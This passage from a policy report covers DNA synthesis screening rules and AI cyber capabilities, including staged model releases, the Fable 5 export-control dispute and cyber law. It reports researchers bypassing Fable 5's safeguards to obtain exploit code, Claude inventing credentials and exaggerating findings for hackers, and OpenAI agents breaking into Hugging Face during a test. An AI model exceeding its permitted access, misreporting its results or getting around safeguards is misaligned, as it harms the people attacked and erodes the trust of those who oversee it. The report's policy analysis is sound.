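A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and faces a ban of up to five years, as under the July policy on dangerous research. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university has a strong reason to control how its scientists buy DNA. Compliance also affects federal payments for the purposes of the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The policy takes effect in phases, ending in October 2027.

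NSTM-6 therefore has stronger duties, verification and penalties than the state AI laws. Suppliers must take specific steps, a public agency tests whether they do, and any research university would fear the penalty. Its main weakness is coverage.

### Four customers, one gene

Suppose four customers order the same gene, which is longer than 50 nucleotides and contains a sequence of concern. One is a university laboratory with a federal grant. Once NSTM-6 is in full force, the laboratory must use a certified supplier, and the supplier must screen the order, check that the laboratory is genuine and keep a record. If a graduate student buys the gene from a cheaper, uncertified company, the university's other grants may be at risk.

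Suppose a biotechnology firm financed by investors orders from the same supplier. The firm has no duty under NSTM-6 and could have ordered from any company. The supplier's duty is less clear. NTI writes that certified suppliers must screen "every order" of 50 or more nucleotides, but also that nothing requires a supplier with both government-funded and private customers to screen the private ones. Presumably the requirement applies only to orders from government-funded customers. The supplier will probably screen the firm's order anyway, since it already has the system and separating customers would be extra work. But if the firm complained about delays, the supplier could stop screening its orders without breaking the policy.

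If a man working alone in a rented laboratory buys synthetic DNA from a company that sells only to private customers, NSTM-6 places no duty on him or the company, and NTI notes that such a company has little reason to pay for screening. Older laws still require government authorisation to make, possess or transfer the genomes of certain dangerous viruses, and a 2004 statute punishes unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus with at least 25 years in prison. A supplier that made such a genome could be breaking the law, so it has some incentive to look at what it is making. But these laws cover a limited set of agents and don't require anyone to check orders.

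NSTM-6 covers a laboratory abroad only if it receives American research money, for example as a partner on a grant. If the laboratory orders from an American company, export controls restrict the shipment of some synthetic genomes and fragments. If it orders from a company in its own country, only local law applies, and few countries have any law on screening.

Imports also create a gap, because a private American buyer can order DNA from a foreign supplier that does not screen. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

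### Private buyers, older machines and NIST's budget

Biosecurity researchers welcomed the policy with reservations in comments to the journal Science, which appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the new rules. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but pointed out that it covers only researchers with federal funding. He also worried that people could split their orders among several suppliers, none of which would see the full order.

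About 25 per cent of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger from this gap, because someone planning an attack, unlike an honest researcher choosing on price and speed, would have a reason to look for a supplier that does not screen.

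The usual reply is that market pressure will extend the rule to everyone. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will start to screen all their customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar argument in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), urging the government to cover whole institutions so that more suppliers would adopt screening. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think American regulation could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

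That estimate applies better to a law covering the whole American market than to NSTM-6. Pharmaceutical companies and contract research firms are among the largest buyers, and many of their purchases involve no federal grant. The policy will probably encourage big suppliers to screen all their customers, but it gives a small supplier with only private customers no such incentive.

Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, raised the problem of older machines. NSTM-6 applies only to newly made synthesizers, and many are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require it. One possible answer is to license both the machines and the chemicals they use, as George Church, a Harvard biologist, proposed in 2004. Controls on the chemicals would affect existing machines too, but would also burden every laboratory that owns one.

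Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

A lack of funding could also undermine the policy's best feature. Drew Endy of Stanford University said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funding. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST had not verified enough screening systems by October 2027, officials would have to postpone the requirement or leave laboratories with few places to buy DNA. Universities face extra work too, and Esvelt expects a heavy load for their biosafety staff.

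Endy nonetheless considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Monrad and colleagues call the policy a big step. Their targets for 2030 are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Their plan therefore allows for some suppliers that do not screen, and relies partly on attackers not knowing which ones. Certification makes this harder to conceal, because laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, and a list of them also shows which are not.

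Gronvall argues that screening is only one safeguard. People can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. This is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but not a reason against extending it to private buyers, since better hospitals would not make an unchecked order safer.

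### Two bills and an open letter

A statute could bind suppliers whoever their customers are. It would also be harder to undo than a White House policy such as the 2024 framework, which lasted barely a year before a new president ordered its replacement. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that makes and sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States, or supplies them with synthesis machines.

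The rules would require suppliers to screen sequences and customers. The department would also set up a system to detect orders split among several suppliers, which would address one of Esvelt's worries. Auditors would check compliance, partly through surprise tests at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status.

The table compares the bill with NSTM-6 for the same four customers.

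| Customer | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded laboratory | Must use a certified supplier, which must screen the order | Must use a compliant supplier, which must screen the order |
| Private firm whose supplier also serves such laboratories | No duty on the firm; the supplier may choose to screen | Supplier must screen the order |
| Private buyer whose supplier does not serve them | No duty on either | Supplier must screen the order |
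| Buyer abroad without US funding | No duty on the buyer | Supplier may have to screen if it also sells to people in the United States |

The bill also has weaknesses. Courts could order a company to stop violating the rules, but the maximum award against it would be $750,000, or $500,000 against an individual. A supplier with $300 million in annual sales makes $750,000 in less than a day. The bill does not expressly require companies to keep records of orders or to report suspicious ones to the police, both of which NSTM-6 requires. It covers companies that synthesise and sell DNA, so a business that only resold other companies' DNA could argue that it was exempt.

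Less is public about the House bill, H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan measure to improve the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, introduced on 31 August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* mentions a House bill, narrower than the Senate's, from Pfluger, a Republican, and Houlahan, a Democrat. This may be the same bill.

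NTI thinks both bills have strengths and wants their sponsors to merge them. Its preferred version would cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, and would have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

Supporters of mandatory screening include people who rarely agree about AI. In an open letter of 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, technologists and former White House officials called on Congress to require screening and record-keeping. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. ChinaTalk lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories.

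The letter concedes that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological risk is "genuinely mixed", but argues that screening makes sense anyway because the danger from synthetic DNA had long been known. This is its most persuasive argument because it does not depend on what later studies of AI's contribution find. The support of AI companies is weaker evidence that the rule is good. They give up very little by signing because, as ChinaTalk observes, most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers.

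### Costs and legitimate research

Support for screening means more when it comes from DNA suppliers, because they would pay for it. Gammack says screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn away business. He still wants a mandate, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, also supports screening for all buyers.

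The cost of screening each order matters more as DNA gets cheaper. Gronvall explained in an older report by the radio station KBIA that software can do most of the screening, but that when there is a close match, a highly paid employee has to work out what the sequence is and whether the customer may have it. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers tried to avoid this expense by checking orders against a fixed list with no human review. The method was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew it within months, after criticism.

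Mehta and Hopkins warn that a mandate could also entrench large suppliers, because they find compliance easier. They propose encouraging independent screening services, which a small supplier could hire instead of building its own system. Public NIST standards would help small suppliers tell which services work.

The main danger for researchers is that a crude rule obstructs useful work. The 2004 smallpox statute, for example, covers any virus with more than 85 per cent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably includes the related virus that doctors use as the smallpox vaccine. The federal advisory board recommended repealing the statute for that reason. S. 3741 is meant to avoid such problems by allowing faster review for established institutions and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. A university with a good record would notice little difference, while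 a new company might wait longer for its first order. That delay seems reasonable, provided that suppliers give newcomers a quick way to prove who they are.

A California bill, AB 1864, would require screening within the state, and legislators in New York have introduced a similar measure. Gammack credits California for acting but warns that companies would struggle with different rules in each state. The open letter's organisers hoped to avoid such differences by asking states to follow existing federal and industry guidelines.

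### Suppliers outside the United States

Few governments elsewhere require screening. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

The European Union's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, including those with only private customers. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. For a supplier with $300 million in sales, the maximum fine would be $15 million, twenty times the maximum in the US Senate bill S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. For now, neither the EU nor the United States requires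 suppliers to screen orders from every private customer.

China matters most among the countries with no national rule. It has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, which wants screening on the agenda of the planned US-China talks on AI. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the international consortium and attest that they screen. Their membership shows that companies outside the United States can also have a business reason to screen, but the commitment is voluntary, and it gives no information about the many smaller companies that have not joined.

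The situation is worse worldwide. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening procedures that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues attribute the low uptake mostly to governments that have not yet considered the issue, and see little active opposition. If they are right, ready-made rules and free software might increase screening considerably.

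No international body can make those governments act. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and obliges them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. A government could cite that obligation in support of a screening law, but the treaty does not mention DNA orders. It also has no verification body, so no inspectors check whether a country's suppliers screen buyers before shipping pathogen genes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has inspectors who visit chemical plants. Negotiators worked for years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the biological treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

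## AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks, and who decides on their release

An attacker can carry out a cyberattack with only software and a network connection, so there is no company that could inspect a product before shipping it, as a DNA supplier can. Efforts to keep AI from helping attackers have therefore concentrated on the models, especially on who may use a powerful one before engineers have repaired the software it could attack.

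### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and running an operation

An attack on faulty software has three stages. Somebody first finds a vulnerability, a flaw that could let an outsider do something the software's owner did not allow. They then build an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Finally, they run an operation against a particular organisation, moving through its network to reach what they want while trying to avoid detection. Many attackers skip the first two stages because a stolen password is often enough to get in.

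A model can be good at one stage and poor at the next. Finding flaws is the ability that defenders need most.

AI has contributed substantially to this first stage. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published 45 days later, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The company also says that verifying the flaws has become a bottleneck, so some may prove less serious than they first appeared.

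Progress on exploits was more sudden. Anthropic reports that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit without human help. It turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as "in a different league". *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons the company restricted it.

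A company may gain from describing its product as uniquely powerful, so outside checks matter. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research institute Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

### The 32-step test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the third stage on simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

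The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network, and the simulation doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, an alarm at the fifth step might lead someone to disconnect the intruder. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

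The test may also understate what an attacker could do with the model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but performance was still improving at that limit, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens.

In May AISI published results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the increase could be due to chance. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could do so.

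A rule that requires only one test before release can miss changes between versions. An official who judged Mythos Preview by the April results would have underestimated the next version AISI tested, which had the same name.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

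These results came after the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio and colleagues), which noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. That statement was about real attacks, so AISI's simulations don't contradict it, but they make it a poor guide to what newer models can do. The absence of defenders in those simulations became less reassuring in July, when, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

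### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude invented some login details and exaggerated some of its findings, so the hackers had to check its results.

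Both the attribution to China and the estimate of Claude's share came from Anthropic, and outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check either. The percentage is also easy to misread. If a person chooses a target and software then makes a thousand attempts to get in, the software has done nearly all the work, but the attack would not have happened without the person.

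The evidence of AI's role is more independent in a case from Mexico. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Gambit had found the hacker's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic banned the accounts after its own investigation. The extent of the theft is less certain, because several agencies said they found no breach. Gambit also sells security services, so it benefits from attention to such attacks.

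Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers cyber cases as well as the biological ones described earlier. As with the espionage campaign, the company chose which cases to publish, and its main evidence is its own record of customers' requests. That record can't include attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

The espionage campaign and the Mexican theft show that hackers find AI useful enough to build an operation around it. Like the biological cases, they don't measure uplift. Both happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they provide little evidence of what an attacker could do with a model that capable.

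### Four releases in six months

Between April and September 2026, companies or officials restricted four releases because of cyber risk. The table shows who made each decision, on what legal basis, and whether anyone could appeal.

| Model | Restriction | Who decided | Legal basis | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations only | Anthropic | The company's own choice | None for an organisation refused access |
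| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Licence needed for foreign nationals' access, which led to a worldwide shutdown | US Commerce Department | Export controls, though lawyers dispute whether they apply | Within the department, with limited access to courts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Preview for partners approved by the administration | OpenAI, at the government's request | A request | No order to appeal against |
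| GPT-6 Astra, September | Full cyber abilities for a small group, and a restricted version for the public | OpenAI | The company's own safety framework | None for a user refused full access |

Staged access means releasing a model or capability first, or only, to vetted users. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to their work. The company argued that other developers would soon have similar capabilities, including some that might not release them safely, and that defenders should use the time before then.

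The government had no formal role in the decision, but in late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The expansion would have brought the total to roughly 120. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing capacity. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that capacity was a constraint and described the talks as collaborative. Anthropic later extended the programme to more organisations in the United States and abroad.

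Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warns that leaving such decisions to a company concentrates power, because one private business now has the means to exploit much of the world's software. This arrangement also gives thieves a stronger reason to steal the model's weights, and vetting users would no longer protect anyone if they succeeded.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra followed a written threshold. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. These criteria cover all three stages of an attack and apply to targets with the kind of defences that AISI's simulations lack.

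OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its model Astra was "Critical", and on 1 September it designated Astra as such. Two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to give more defenders access to a less restricted version.

The Critical designation therefore still allowed a release but determined which users would get which abilities. OpenAI judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough to enforce those differences in access.

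### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, which was intended for the general public, has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing the export controls described earlier. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

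A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had got around the model's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

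Anthropic later published tests to support its account. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The company was testing its own product. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. That assessment supports Anthropic's general claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was.

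The order's legal basis was uncertain too. Commerce can require a licence for a particular export by writing to the company, and the requirement takes effect at once. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this framework plausible on its face, but it is hard to say what Anthropic was exporting. The model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad asks a question. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

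Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter applied to the models themselves, not to particular answers. It mainly argues that a person who uses a model never receives the technology behind it. American officials have, for similar reasons, treated cloud computing as a service that export controls don't cover.

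Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This concern is real, and Anthropic has raised it as a complaint. But under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

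The order was also oddly broad. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. The letter did not explain what military intelligence use the restriction was meant to prevent.

A company can appeal to a senior official in the department that issued the order. Going to court is harder, because the export control statute excludes the usual grounds for challenging an agency's decision. A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit.

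The order also influenced OpenAI, which it did not bind. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that in late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the administration. The government had only asked it to, but OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its two best products within hours. It complied while warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Because the government made a request instead of issuing an order, OpenAI and its customers had no written finding to contest.

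Anthropic does not object to the government having power to block a release, but it wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. At present, the body that tests models can't restrict them, and the office that restricted Fable 5 doesn't specialise in testing models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that export officials act only on a written finding from the testing center. It acknowledges that companies may share less with testers if what they disclose can lead to a ban. War on the Rocks argues for a narrow emergency power with strict time limits and court review.

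### Defenders outside the programme

Restricting a model also hinders defenders. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and even some that are probably harmless. Blocked requests, which include requests to find vulnerabilities, go to the weaker Opus 4.8. After the dispute with the government, Anthropic added a classifier that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

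A hospital might employ two engineers to maintain its custom software. Mythos 5 could help them find flaws in it, but they are unlikely to be among its selected users, and Fable 5 will probably refuse to help. If the hospital also uses a common operating system, that system's maintainers may have access to Mythos 5 and can send fixes to everyone who uses it. This is the best argument for giving access first to people who maintain widely used software, although doing so does little to protect the hospital's custom software.

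The June order temporarily made the problem worse, since it also cut off the vetted defenders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all. This claim is probably too strong, because nobody can rule out that a determined attacker would have developed Amazon's method into something more dangerous. But if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have done the same things with other models that remained available throughout the shutdown.

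A shared way to judge such discoveries might have avoided the dispute. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale that would score each method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

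By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same. Officials could cite the scale when they act, and companies could cite it when they object. But AI companies are writing the scale, and officials can ignore it unless it becomes law.

### How long the head start lasts

Staged access works only while attackers lack a model of similar ability. Open-weight models limit that period, because a developer that publishes its weights can't choose its users or cut them off later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap between the best open and closed models at about four to eight months. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar general ability would appear between August and December 2026.

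The estimate is rough because it concerns general ability, and the ability to develop exploits could spread faster or more slowly. Kimi K2.7 succeeded with the flaws in Amazon's report, but so did Anthropic's weaker models. Its success therefore doesn't show that open-weight models had caught up by June on the harder tasks where Mythos Preview stood out.

NDTV Profit reports that critics thought the Fable 5 shutdown had given Chinese open-source developers valuable time. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, which is a short time to train a better model, though some customers may have switched to a Chinese one. A more lasting problem is that an American export order can't withdraw a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. A policy that restricts only American companies therefore delays the spread of these abilities without preventing it.

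Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly defenders use it. Glasswing's partners were finding flaws faster than people could verify and repair them. A repair also protects only the organisations that install it. Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards turned off, could build exploits for already repaired flaws, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. An organisation that takes six months to install a security update could still be unprotected when the delay ends.

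## Laws on cyberattacks carried out with AI

Most laws on cyberattacks apply regardless of the tools the attacker used. They matter most once attackers have a powerful model, because restricting its release can no longer stop them. Suppose a gang abroad downloads an open-weight model and uses it to steal a hospital's patient records through a flaw in the hospital's appointment software. Criminal law applies to the gang, and security law applies to the hospital and the company that wrote the software. Information-sharing law protects the hospital if it warns others, and international law applies if a government was behind the gang.

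### Punishing the intruder

The main American statute against cyberattacks is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to enter a computer intentionally without authorisation and take information from it, or to damage it deliberately by sending malicious code. The Act doesn't mention AI, and there is little need for it to. Gang members who use an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers have used a tool to break in, just as if they had written the code themselves.

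The June 2026 executive order on AI therefore created no new crime. According to Mondaq, it directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI or agents to get into computers illegally, under this statute and the wire fraud and identity fraud laws.

The statute applies to everyone, and some offences carry ten years in prison or more. But it is written for cases where a person meant to break in. Just Security points out that OpenAI never intended its models to attack other companies when the models broke into Hugging Face, which makes that case much harder to prosecute than the gang's.

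The statute also lets victims sue intruders, but it bars claims for the negligent design of software. The hospital could sue the gang but probably couldn't find it. To sue the software company or the model's developer, the hospital would need another legal basis, such as a contract or ordinary negligence law.

Borders are the biggest practical obstacle to prosecution. American prosecutors can charge people abroad who attack American computers, but Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, has made cooperation easier among roughly 80 countries, but Russia and China have not joined. Its members must outlaw computer intrusion, help each other preserve electronic evidence quickly and maintain a 24-hour contact point. A member that refuses to extradite someone because he is its citizen must refer the case to its own prosecutors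 if asked.

The United Nations adopted a wider cybercrime convention in December 2024. Russia, which first proposed it, and China signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It would let governments ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear this will help authoritarian states pursue their critics. A member could refuse a request that it thought would harm its sovereignty or security, so a government that shelters hackers could join and continue to shelter them.

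AI also affects what evidence is available. In the Mexican case, investigators could read the hacker's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic had its own records of the accounts. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such records with a developer, so even a fully cooperative foreign police force might have nothing to hand over.

Some American companies want legal permission to hack back when they are attacked. The statute that forbids a gang to break into a hospital's computers also forbids the hospital to break into the gang's, even to delete stolen records. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reports that the administration's cyber strategy has revived debate about changing this, and that a bill introduced in August 2025 would let the president authorise private action against attackers. Such action could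 harm third parties, because intruders often work through other people's hacked machines. A hospital's defensive AI agent could trace an attack to a school's server and disable it within seconds, before anybody noticed that the school was also a victim.

### Duties to secure systems and report attacks

Security law tries to make attacks less likely to succeed, and it doesn't depend on catching the attackers. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large organisations in critical sectors such as energy, health and transport, along with some smaller ones. They must take proportionate precautions, including access controls, backups and checks on their suppliers' security. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

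The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of software and connected devices to design products securely, fix flaws without delay and, in most cases, provide free security updates for at least five years. The act set September 2026 as the start date for its reporting duties and December 2027 for most of its other duties. It excludes most standalone online services and non-commercial open-source software. The maker of a hospital's appointment software may therefore have these duties if it sells a program to install, but not if it sells access to a website.

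The United States has no general equivalent for software makers. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making them liable when their products failed to meet basic standards. The Los Angeles Times' *White House cyber plan would hold software companies liable for attacks* (2023) predicted resistance from business and congressional Republicans, and Congress did not pass such a law before Biden left office.

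Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but its duties take effect only when the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues a final rule. The agency's 2024 draft would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. The agency delayed its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, has lobbied to narrow the law because of the paperwork, according to Computer Weekly's *US trade body calls on Washington to cut cyber red tape*.

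| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in critical sectors | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Details within 72 hours; final report about a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Details within 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix |
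| US reporting law of 2022 | Critical-infrastructure organisations named in the final rule | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has happened; within 24 hours of paying a ransom | Updates when substantial new information appears |

Size limits spare small organisations an expense they may not be able to afford, but they also exempt many of the weakest targets. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) quotes Olivia Shen, a security researcher at the University of Sydney, as saying that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". A legal duty alone would do little for a clinic with no security staff, which would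 also need money or a shared security service.

### Whether the deadlines suit machine speed

A reporting deadline is meant to let the authorities warn other organisations, since it cannot protect the one that has already been attacked. Whether 24 hours is fast enough therefore depends on how long the attacker's whole campaign lasts.

If a gang ran 50 agents at once and each needed two hours to attack a hospital, it could attack 600 hospitals in 24 hours. If the first victim noticed immediately but took the full 24 hours allowed for reporting, the warning would come too late for the other 599. An automatic alert sent within ten minutes could help nearly all of them if their systems acted on it without waiting for a person.

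Real campaigns have so far been slower. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 as months of skilled work compressed into a few days. A warning after 24 hours would still have been useful against a campaign of that length, if a victim had noticed the intrusion. The present deadlines are reasonable for publicly known attacks, but they leave little margin if attacks become faster.

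Just Security notes that attackers have long found and exploited flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and expects autonomous systems to widen the gap. In June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cut the deadline for federal officials to fix serious flaws in their networks to three days, citing threats from AI, according to a Reuters report relayed by *Розвідки Five Eyes*, a Ukrainian news article from Головне в Україні. The deadline does not apply to private hospitals.

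A three-day deadline for installing security updates is hard for staff to meet, yet it still leaves an AI agent ample time to attack. An agent that turned a published flaw into an exploit in six hours would have 66 hours to use it against an agency that met the deadline exactly. A much shorter deadline might also cause harm, because a hurried update can disable a system that doctors depend on. No deadline helps with a flaw that only the attacker knows about, because no update exists yet.

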